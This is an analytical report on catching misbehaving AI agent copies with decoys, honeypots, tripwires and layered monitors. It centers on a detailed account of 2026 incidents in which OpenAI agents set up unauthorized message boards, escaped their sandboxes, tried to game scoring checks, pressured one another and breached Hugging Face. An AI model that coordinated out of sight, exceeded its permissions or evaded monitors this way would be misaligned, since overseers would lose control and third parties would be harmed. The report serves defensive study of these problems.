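A developer could instead look for copies with different tasks that all use something none of the tasks requires, such as a particular database. It could also run some copies in isolation and measure how similar they are. If copies with a shared channel are more alike than isolated copies doing the same tasks, they are probably influencing one another. The developer then can't treat the copies as independent when it estimates how well its decoys work, although the influence isn't misconduct in itself, since copies may share useful notes.

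### Decoys in the field

Decoys can also help identify which member of a large group misused data. *CanaryTrap* (Farooqi, Musa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,024 apps that connect to Facebook accounts. Such apps can ask for a user's email address, so the researchers gave each app an address created for the test and monitored the incoming mail for more than a year. They counted a message as potential misuse if its sender had no recognizable connection to the app. Sixteen apps (1.6%) had shared their address with such senders.

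A separate address for every app takes a lot of work, so Farooqi and colleagues also tried a design that needs fewer. They arranged the apps in a grid and gave each one two addresses, one shared across its row and one shared down its column. If unexpected mail arrives at a row address and a column address, the app where they cross is the likely source. A grid with 32 rows and 32 columns covers 1,024 apps with 64 addresses.

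The grid found only nine of the 16 apps. Farooqi and colleagues blame this mainly on apps that behaved inconsistently and on easily fixed flaws in the setup. Inconsistent behavior is a serious problem for a grid because both addresses have to receive mail. If each address of a misbehaving app has an independent 75% chance of receiving mail, there is only a nine-in-16 (56%) chance that both will.

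A developer could use the same design to learn which copy's files a leaked password came from. With a grid, 1,000 copies need only 64 fake passwords, but the grid works best when misconduct is rare. If two copies in different rows and columns leak their passwords, the alarms could point to any of four copies, and if many leak at once, the developer can't tell which ones did. Copies of one model may well misbehave together, so giving each copy its own password is safer, and software can generate as many as needed.

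According to Facebook's advertising records, nine advertisers that the researchers couldn't link to any app had used the planted addresses to target ads. Facebook didn't disclose which address each advertiser had used, so the researchers couldn't trace the leaks. A decoy can identify the source of a leak only if the operator of the system where it turns up reports which decoy it was. The study also couldn't detect misuse that never led to an email or an ad.

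Other field decoys are meant to catch AI agents that attack servers. Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, put poorly protected servers on the internet as honeypots. The servers' output contained instructions that a language model would probably follow and a simple program would ignore. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured how quickly each attacker responded. In their own tests, AI agents often replied within about 1.5 seconds, and people usually took noticeably longer.

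In the first three months, the honeypots recorded 7,584,034 attempts. Eight attackers followed the planted instructions, and one of them also passed the speed test. These early results are weak evidence of how common AI attackers are today. Even at the time, the honeypots covered a tiny part of the internet, and more capable agents may have preferred more valuable targets.

The seven possible agents are also weak evidence. If the instruction test wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, it would produce seven or eight false alarms across all the attempts. Palisade Research had not yet measured its method's accuracy. In one session that triggered the instruction test, the attacker often waited more than ten seconds between commands, a pace that looked more like a person's than an AI agent's.

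The total amounts to about 84,000 attempts a day, compared with the five or ten alerts a day in Spitzner's argument for honeypots. Anyone can reach a server on the open internet, and automated programs attack such servers all the time, so contact with a decoy there means very little. Contact with the same decoy inside a company's network would be far more informative. Anyone using decoys on the open internet to detect AI agents that have escaped a developer's control will need a second test to distinguish those agents from ordinary attackers.

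### When the attackers can adapt

Slammer ran the same code on every machine, and the computers in the 2011 scan followed one operator's orders. In a May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that this uniformity has helped defenders, because one software fix or one known pattern can stop every infected machine that follows the same plan. They argue that AI agents will take away this advantage because agents can decide what to do at each step and write new code as they go, so a pattern from one attack may not match the next. The researchers also expect attackers to divide their work among several models and companies, which would leave no single observer with enough data to detect the attack.

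The report supports its claim about variety with evidence that agents can carry out attacks. In a September 2025 case, Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with AI agents doing 80% to 90% of the work. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though only against a small, weakly defended network. Neither finding measures how much one agent's attack differs from another's. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know almost nothing yet about the patterns such agents leave, so their claim is a prediction.

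One reason to expect less variety among copies of one model is that Fortuna and Bertalanič found strong correlations on exam questions. Human attackers have recognizable habits too. Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, argue that people who spread password guesses over many machines will probably save effort by using the same software on all of them, and that defenders can link the machines by identifying that software. An attacker could replace the software, but copies of a model can't replace their weights.

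Adaptive agents can disguise their code more easily than their shared targets. Agents collecting data from one database all have to reach it, whatever methods they use. Javed and Paxson's method relied on shared targets and failed logins and didn't require knowing what software the attackers used, so it should work better against adaptive agents than a list of known patterns would.

The loss of correlation that Mittelsteadt and colleagues predict would weaken software fixes and defenses based on known patterns, but it could make decoys more effective. If copies vary more in what they do, they get more independent chances to touch a decoy. For a decoy that each copy has an average 1% chance of touching, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.01 raises the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 copies from 14% to 91%.

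This benefit depends on how the copies adapt. They become more independent if each adjusts to its own task, but if they read about one another's failures, they may all learn to avoid the same decoy. Neither Slammer's copies nor the computers in the 2011 scan learned from one another. The scan's operator adjusted the search twice in the first day, but all the learning went through that one person or group. These records therefore can't show how quickly a warning would spread among AI copies.

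### Watching strangers and watching one's own agents

A developer knows much more about its own agents than a network defender knows about the machines attacking its network. The Slammer sensors covered one internet address in 16,384, while a developer can in principle record every action of every copy it runs, and can often read the agents' reasoning. The developer sees less when customers run the agents or when the misconduct happens on another company's systems.

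Traffic to an unused address is nearly always unwanted, so the sensors in San Diego had little legitimate activity to separate from the scan. Developers lack this advantage because AI agents misbehave in the same folders and with the same tools they use for ordinary work. Planted decoys are the closest equivalent a company has to unused addresses.

Complete records also don't raise an alarm by themselves. The San Diego sensor recorded every probe that reached it in 2011, but the researchers still had to find the pattern. They read through the target addresses by hand and began to suspect that the computers were following a common order. When they mapped the addresses in the usual way, the map filled up evenly over twelve days, and they could confirm the order only after rearranging it.

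## The OpenAI agent incidents of May to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in places where the company hadn't meant them to write. One group used a server inside OpenAI, and hundreds of its agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other group wrote on public German-language wikis. Both groups left long records that make it possible to work out how soon anyone noticed and how fast information moved between copies.

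### Notes on a package server

OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated computing environments with little or no direct access to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so the company ran a package server where they could download it, and gave them all the same login. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes how this server became a shared channel.

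On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login let them write to the server, so they didn't have to break into anything. By May 26, some agents had reached the open internet, partly with help from what they had read on the server. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In its account, OpenAI mentions no action in response.

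On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond. Staff traced the sweep to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

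It went on for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the server late on July 4. The outage triggered an alert on July 5, and this time staff found that somebody with administrator powers had changed the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' logins and set up a new server, which erased the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why the communication between agents mattered.

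Bostrom had warned that a tripwire adds no safety if the project makes a small adjustment and switches the system back on. OpenAI's repairs were more than cosmetic, since staff blocked the route to administrator control and removed the shared login from new runs. But they treated the problem as a server fault, and the agents still tended to look for one another when the tests resumed.

### A new board within a day

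The first agents in the new round of tests started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By 16:01 the next day, 19 hours later, agents were using a different method to leave notes on the rebuilt server. The board that most of them eventually used opened around 23:00.

The figures for what followed come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

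On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on July 11, the agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack over the next two days. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. The agents ran commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

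About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes learned to use improvised channels during training, which had rewarded the habit. Erasing the messages on July 6 therefore did not undo what the model had learned.

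The copies also kept having the same ideas separately. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had opened one hours before. Two agents each invented a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. With this kind of dependence, a thousand copies count as far fewer independent ones. In these incidents, it also meant that closing one channel did not guarantee that agents wouldn't open another.

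These numbers come from unusual conditions, so the share of agents that misbehaved is not a good estimate for ordinary use. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and left out the instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. Many of the tasks also seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the test with its product setup.

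### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The company collects security signals from across its systems and uses a language model to separate the real ones from the noise. A combination of several signals revealed the attack.

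Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27 with a detailed timeline. noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the attackers' last action at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut their access. Detection therefore came at most 58 hours after the first confidential data leaked, a period that included a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal in this incident took longer.

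The company's tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody raised their priority or combined them in time. Pooling therefore matters for alarms as well as for raw activity. The timeline lists about 12,700 actions from July 11 onward, 91% of them before July 13.

Investigators then lost time trying to analyze the attackers' commands with commercial language models. The models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A developer that relies on a model to investigate its own agents should check in advance that the model will do the work.

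OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the news. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Its own alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server, with nothing that pointed to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the link to Hugging Face emerged on July 20, when OpenAI asked the company to cancel some logins found among the agents' files and learned that it had already done so.

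### Four warnings

OpenAI had four chances to recognize what was happening, counting the outage.

| Date | What drew attention | Days since the first note | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the board | 14 | No action on record |
| June 27 | Port-sweep alert | 46 | Traced it to a test and let the run continue |
| July 5 | Alert after the server went down | 54 | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests two days later |
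| July 19 | Alert about unusual account activity | 68 | Stopped the runs |

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, staff knew that agents in a hacking test were passing messages through a server meant to supply software, but staff lacked a reason to treat this as misconduct by a group.

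OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but the setting may have contributed. A port sweep is roughly what one expects from agents told to find and attack weaknesses. The alarm was accurate, but it was weak evidence that anything was wrong, because well-behaved agents in the same test could have set it off too. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

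The agents' combined activity was much easier to interpret. By July 20, the part of the server's storage that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the board. METR's first impression was that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary software downloads. A daily count of what the agents were writing to the server might have shown that something was badly wrong, without anyone reading a message. A single agent's share, around 60 messages and files in five days, would have been less striking.

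Reviewing a random sample of runs might also have worked. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many agents it launched, but suppose there were 20,000. Once 1,200 of them had joined the board, a sample of 50 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, by the nuclear inspectors' formula. In the first three hours, when only 53 had posted, the same chance would have required a sample of about 1,100. Staff could have reduced that number by sampling only runs on tasks that no model had ever solved. If those tasks accounted for 22% of all runs and 93% of the offenders, about 260 checks would have been enough. Transcripts ran to as many as several million words or word fragments each, so in practice a model would have had to read them.

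Staff made the right decision after the last alarm, but they didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37 on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI reported all runs of the research model's family shut down by July 23, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. The response latency was therefore ten days, measured until the last copy stopped. The harm formula counts each hour of that delay once for every copy still misbehaving.

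Some of the agents active on July 19 were copies of a different internal model and had used material that earlier agents left on the server. When a shutdown stops copies but doesn't remove their shared channel, everything they wrote there remains.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

The second case became public only because outsiders looked for it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an analysis that four researchers published on September 4, 2026, describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that called themselves OpenAI agents. Most of the posts were on one old German-language wiki that had otherwise received about 20 edits in ten years.

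The agents had to look up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for later ones. They could read the internet but weren't supposed to write to it, yet they found a way to do so and saved answers for one another on the wiki.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | First attempt to edit a public wiki |
| May 24 | First successful post on the German wiki |
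| June 16 | Activity jumps, and agents begin to address one another directly |
| June 19 | An agent notices that the wiki's administrator is deleting pages and makes a backup |
| June 20 | An agent posts a tip for getting around network limits, and another reports success with it 14 minutes later |
| June 21 | First visits from network addresses linked to OpenAI |
| June 22 | The posts stop, apart from a few on July 1 and 2 |
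| June 26 | Visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI |

The researchers infer from the visits that OpenAI discovered the wiki on June 21 and stopped the agents a day later. If so, OpenAI took four weeks from the first successful post, or five days from the jump in activity, to discover it, but then responded quickly. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't explicitly mention the wiki, and the researchers had only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning.

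They think the two groups of agents were separate. Visits from OpenAI peaked on June 26. The port-sweep alert came the next day, when on-call staff found a second group of agents passing notes and advised that their run could continue. If the visitors were OpenAI staff, people in the company had seen two unauthorized message boards within a week, but there is no sign that anyone connected them. A single incident is easy to attribute to one faulty test, but two groups of agents independently doing the same thing would have been much better evidence of a problem with the models.

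The wiki worked almost like a honeypot because so few people had any reason to edit it. Its administrator was deleting the agents' pages at least two days before the first visit from OpenAI. As at Hugging Face, an outsider was dealing with the agents before OpenAI was.

### How fast a tip reaches other copies

The 14 minutes on June 20 are a rare measurement of how long one agent takes to find another's advice, try it and report back. In the earlier example of a delayed warning, copies recognize a decoy nine times as often as they touch it, and each touches it at a rate of 0.01 per hour. If the first copy to recognize it can warn the others only after 14 minutes, the chance that at least one copy touches it anyway is 91% with 1,000 copies and 29% with 100, so the decoy still works fairly well against the larger group but not the smaller one.

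Although one agent could read a tip quickly, news that mattered to the whole group took hours to change what most of its members did. An agent posted Hugging Face credentials to the board on the package server at 05:04 on July 11, within half an hour of the first leak. The number of agents joining the attack peaked between 08:00 and 09:00, and hundreds more shifted to it around noon. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined the board, so a warning there wouldn't have reached them.

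Both examples concern useful tips, which an agent has to put into practice. A warning to leave something alone takes no work to follow, so it could take effect as soon as a copy reads it.

### Warnings about a check that didn't exist

The agents on the package server warned one another about what they thought was a kind of tripwire. Within hours of opening the board, they had worked out how to get the answers that the test expected. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scoring program would search each agent's record for where the answer first appeared and fail any agent that had got it by cheating. They called such agents "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task.

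METR believes OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in the answers and received full marks. A description in a public document was enough to change the behavior of hundreds of copies, and the board spread the mistake to agents that might not have made it on their own.

This is only partly encouraging for a developer. The imaginary check kept agents from submitting answers they had obtained by cheating, but it didn't make them give up. They started large joint projects to learn how the scoring worked and how to satisfy it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the scoring program, or information about it, as a reason, and for about 60 it was the main motive. A language model sorted these reasons and the investigators didn't check its work closely,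 so the counts are rough.

Publicizing a tripwire may therefore lead copies to avoid the act that would set it off, but also to put effort into finding out how it works, which can do more harm than the original act. That fits the trials with human intruders, where a vague warning about decoys changed people's behavior without teaching them to avoid the alarms. The agents spent days on the question but never discovered their error.

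### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments on the board could make an agent fail its own task. For instance, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to attack, just to see what would happen. One coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers, mainly agents with little working time left. The recruiters could be insistent. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds. The volunteer had written in its reasoning, "We should obey collective," and it apparently decided to go ahead.

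Agents built their own tripwires, small programs that would send a message to the board when the scoring program ran, after the agent had stopped. Agents set off the first ones by accident and had to post apologies for the false alarms. The agent that proposed the idea removed its own tripwire at the last minute because it decided the risk to its task was too great. Another agent got help from a dozen or more others, and its tripwire sent back a small piece of information that later agents used.

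The earlier example, in which a group sacrifices a few copies to learn which passwords work, only assumed that copies might behave this way. In these incidents, copies of a real model accepted similar losses without any person telling them to. They often had little to lose, since many believed they had already spoiled their own task. A copy that has touched a decoy and expects to be stopped would also have little to lose, so an alarm that stops only that copy gives it little reason to hold back.

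The other agents also noticed when one disappeared. One agent volunteered to run an experiment that might crash its environment and said it would report the result. When it went silent, other agents expressed growing concern over the next ten minutes, then declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. Later, agents set up automatic signals that would show on the board exactly when one of them had gone down. A developer that quietly removes one copy from a group like this can expect the rest to notice within minutes.

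The agents didn't always understand what they noticed. When Hugging Face canceled its stolen logins on July 13, one agent posted that a login no longer worked, much like the note in the planted-password example. Another ran into a similar failure, assumed the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Defenders may gain some time if their response looks like an ordinary fault.

Few agents refused to take part, and objections were much rarer than in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment. METR found that agents often recognized the attack as outside their task, and describes one that judged it malicious and stayed away. An agent that stays away without reporting the attack does not raise an alarm.

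### Would OpenAI's later monitoring have been in time?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of internal coding agents to training runs and tests. The company says the extended system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The monitor could plausibly have raised the alarm before the first leak. The new board opened about 60 hours before the leak, so the monitor would have had roughly a day and a half. The agents' messages and reasoning also contained warning signs. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board, and another noted in its reasoning that it had permission to attack the test server but not Hugging Face. In separate preliminary tests on records from the incident, an automatic reviewer from OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

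But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and says hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behavior. It doesn't describe the test behind the claim or give a false-alarm rate. That rate matters especially in a hacking test, where nearly every agent does things that would be alarming elsewhere. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, staff would have 200 false alarms to review.

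METR's own experience is another reason for caution. Its investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. Better instructions helped somewhat. OpenAI's monitor may do better, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the claim, and METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response.

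A page sent more than a day before the breach might also have come too late to protect others. By the morning of July 9, 44 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face, agents were already running commands on a system that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put online.

The events of June are the strongest reason to doubt OpenAI's claim. The port-sweep alert gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, and staff correctly identified the message board, but the run continued. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had judged the situation differently or had instructions to stop the run. OpenAI has since introduced such instructions, so its claim depends as much on the instructions as on the monitor.

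### Where decoys might have caught the agents

Neither case tested decoys. OpenAI's report mentions them only among the measures the company is adding, and Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't describe any. The four warnings came from a person, an outage and two detectors of unusual activity. We can still ask where the agents would have encountered a decoy.

One possible place for a tripwire was among the exposed logins. The agent that found them on July 10 collected 14, and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face before it shared them. An intruder that tests every login it finds will try any decoys among them, however few there are. A decoy among the 14 could have alerted Hugging Face 19 hours before the first leak. On its own, though, the alert might have meant little, because anyone on the internet could have found and tried the same logins.

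A decoy inside OpenAI's network would have been more informative. Many of the agents were searching for solutions to their tasks, so a file that appeared to contain solutions would have attracted them, and no well-behaved agent would have had a reason to open it. The board would probably have led more agents to the file at first, since agents posted useful finds there for everyone. If one of them had then recognized the file as a trap, the warning would have spread through the board too.

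Such an alarm would have been harder to dismiss than a port sweep, because the test told agents to attack one particular program, not to open a file of stolen answers on another server. Staff on June 27 would have had evidence of cheating rather than of hacking, which the test called for. They would still have had to decide whether to stop one agent or all of them.

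## Monitoring coverage and response times in practice

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. Its agents began leaving notes on the package server two months later, but none of the four warnings that summer came from this monitor.

### What the 0.1% left out

The figure covered only the agents that OpenAI's staff use to write and change code. The unmonitored remainder came mostly from custom or local setups. The figure did not include training runs or tests, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused more on internal coding than on research. The first message board began in a training run, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test.

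A coverage figure can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to monitoring across the whole company. Suppose coding agents do 60% of a developer's agent work, and monitors cover 99.9% of that work and nothing else. Overall coverage is then about 60%. If misconduct is three times as common in the unmonitored work, the monitors cover only a third of the misconduct. OpenAI's hacking tests ran with safeguards disabled and included many apparently impossible tasks, so such a difference is plausible.

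For a developer with 100,000 coding runs a day, the remaining 0.1% could amount to 100 unmonitored runs. Those could include all ten bad runs from the earlier example if misconduct clustered in custom setups.

Coverage also doesn't measure how often a monitor recognizes misconduct in the sessions it reads. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, along with others they hadn't reported. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they notice. If employees had reported 30 cases, the monitor could still be missing almost 10% of the kind of misconduct they notice and a larger share of other misconduct.

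OpenAI also said that several monitors, including older models, read each session. This should reduce the blind spots that closely related models share, provided the older models can follow what the newer ones do. But the company has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning, and that further declines could soon undermine its confidence in current monitors. Fake passwords avoid this problem because they don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

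### OpenAI's monitoring since the summer

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools. By late October, the monitoring extended to training, tests, internal use and some external deployments, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system's coverage as of July 21, which OpenAI has since narrowed.

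OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models need monitoring too if they share servers with stronger ones. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The system has four automated layers. The first uses activation probes to look for signs of misconduct in a model's internal activity. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond.

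Layers of monitoring can make the base-rate fallacy less of a problem. Suppose there are four layers, and each one after the first checks only the runs that the previous one flagged. If the first layer wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 good runs, and each later layer filters out 90% of the false alarms it receives, staff get one false alarm instead of 1,000. But real alarms have to pass through the same layers, so if each layer flags 90% of the bad runs it checks, only 66% of bad runs reach staff.

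Both calculations assume that the layers make independent mistakes. If the layers tend to agree, more of the real alarms get through, but more of the false ones do too.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat it. METR (2026), an outside organization, reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed, but none that seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but they do not measure how often agents get past the monitor in ordinary work.

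### From a flag to a pause

Under its August plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

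OpenAI said in March that it already sent the more serious cases from its coding agents to human reviewers within 30 minutes, so the first 30-minute target isn't new. The larger changes are the wider coverage and the rule about pausing. Staff let the run continue after the June alert. Under the new rule they would need a reason to do that, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it.

Staff could still have dismissed that alert as normal for a hacking test. But OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. The message board would have fit that description even if the port sweep did not.

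Together the two targets allow up to an hour between the flag and the decision to pause. On July 19, staff began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the earlier example, where 1,000 misbehaving copies each do one unit of harm an hour, meeting the new targets would reduce the harm after the alarm from about 5,600 units to 1,000, if every copy stopped at once.

In July the agents didn't all stop at once, and the last known copy of the research model ran for another ten days. OpenAI's plan sets no time limit for the shutdown itself, though the company is building tools to find and halt runs by workload, type of agent or test. Responders also had to do more than stop the agents. In the first hours of July 20, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

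A monitor can also pause a session without waiting for security staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows a long session as it develops, pauses it when something looks wrong and asks the user whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by recreating a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

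That is encouraging, but the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct in each replay, so the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. The method also relies on a user who knows the task and can answer quickly, and a test with thousands of agents may not have such a user for every session.

### Is an hour fast enough?

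The timeline in OpenAI's incident report makes it possible to compare the one-hour target with what agents did that summer.

| What the agents did | Time |
|---|---|
| From uploading a file to Hugging Face to the first leak | 3 minutes |
| From gaining administrator access to the package server to creating a second administrator account | 22 minutes |
| From the first leak to sharing stolen logins on the board | 26 minutes |
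| From the first command on a Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access on several groups of machines | Under 13 hours |
| From sharing exposed logins on the board to the first leak | 19 hours |

A one-hour response time is too slow to interrupt most single steps. It also lets a tip pass through four agents in turn, if each exchange takes 14 minutes, as one did on the German wiki. But the whole attack took days, so a pause within an hour could have prevented most of it.

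If a monitor had flagged the first leak immediately, at 04:38 on July 11, and staff had taken the full hour to respond, the stolen logins would have been on the board for 34 minutes by the time of the pause. The agents didn't run their first command on a Hugging Face machine until 16:07, more than ten hours later. An alarm the previous day, when an agent shared the exposed logins, would have left 18 hours to spare after a one-hour response.

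For an attack like this one, an earlier alarm helps more than a faster response. Cutting the response time from an hour to ten minutes saves 50 minutes, while a decoy near the start of the agents' search could save most of a day. A faster response would help more against misconduct that takes only one step, such as deleting a database.

Leaked information can also keep spreading after a quick response. An OpenAI model was supposed to post its contest results only on the company's internal chat. Instead, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries in the contest that cite the post, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The information was harmless, but a leaked password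 or a description of a decoy could spread in the same way.

### When alerts have to wait

A 30-minute deadline assumes that someone is free to investigate. Suppose one team handles severe alerts one at a time, each takes 30 minutes, and they arrive at random. If u is the share of time the team is busy and S is the time each alert takes, queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on an alert as

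uS / (2(1 − u))

| Alerts a day | Share of time the team is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 42% | 11 minutes |
| 40 | 83% | 75 minutes |
| 46 | 96% | 5 hours 45 minutes |

At 48 alerts a day the team has no spare time, and the queue grows without limit. Waits become long well below that number, so a team can eventually clear every alert and still miss its deadline on most days. Alerts about copies of one model would probably make waits even longer, because they tend to arrive in bursts.

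Halving the number of alerts can therefore cut response times by much more than half. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a simulated exercise in which security analysts worked with an AI assistant trained on two years of incident data. The assistant halved the number of alerts people had to review, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. In the queueing example, going from 40 alerts a day to 20 shortens the wait from 75 minutes to 11.

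Even with the assistant, the average response in that exercise took longer than the hour OpenAI allows, although the two kinds of incident may not be comparable. The analysts at first checked everything the assistant produced, and let it handle routine decisions only after it had proved reliable. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that such a system might learn to reduce the number of alerts even if that meant missing attacks, or that an attacker might mislead it with instructions hidden in the text it reads.

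Other figures on attacks come from security companies, which benefit from alarming numbers and can count only the attacks they see. Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 stole data four times as fast as the fastest quarter did a year earlier. CrowdStrike reports that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 used no malicious software, because the intruders used tools already on the victim's systems. If CrowdStrike's figure is even roughly right, human intruders increasingly resemble misbehaving AI agents, which also use ordinary tools and real logins. That would make decoys more useful compared with detectors that look for known malicious code.

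The time before an alarm can be far longer than the time between the alarm and the response. At OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the package server on April 20, which was 90 days before the alert that led staff to stop the runs. After a delay that long, responding in one hour rather than six makes little difference, unless the agents do most of their damage near the end.

### Planned tripwires and honeypots for agents

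OpenAI included "deception-based tripwires" in its August plan but didn't disclose how many there will be or where. Withholding these details is sensible if agents can read the company's publications, since a public description of a scoring check changed the behavior of hundreds of agents in July. But it also keeps outsiders from judging how well the tripwires work. An independent tester could publish how often agents triggered the tripwires without revealing what they were.

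The plan also includes automatic probes that regularly test whether security controls still work. Decoys need this kind of test because a broken one looks the same as one that no agent has touched. If the company tests each decoy once a week, a fault will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots for AI agents. Within a company, they would put decoys where no agent has permission to work. One example is a file that looks like a model's weights and raises an alarm when an agent reads, edits or moves it. On the open internet, decoys could imitate resources that an agent operating without human control would need, such as computing power, cloud passwords or cryptocurrency. Nobody has yet solved the problem of telling such an agent from one that a person is directing.

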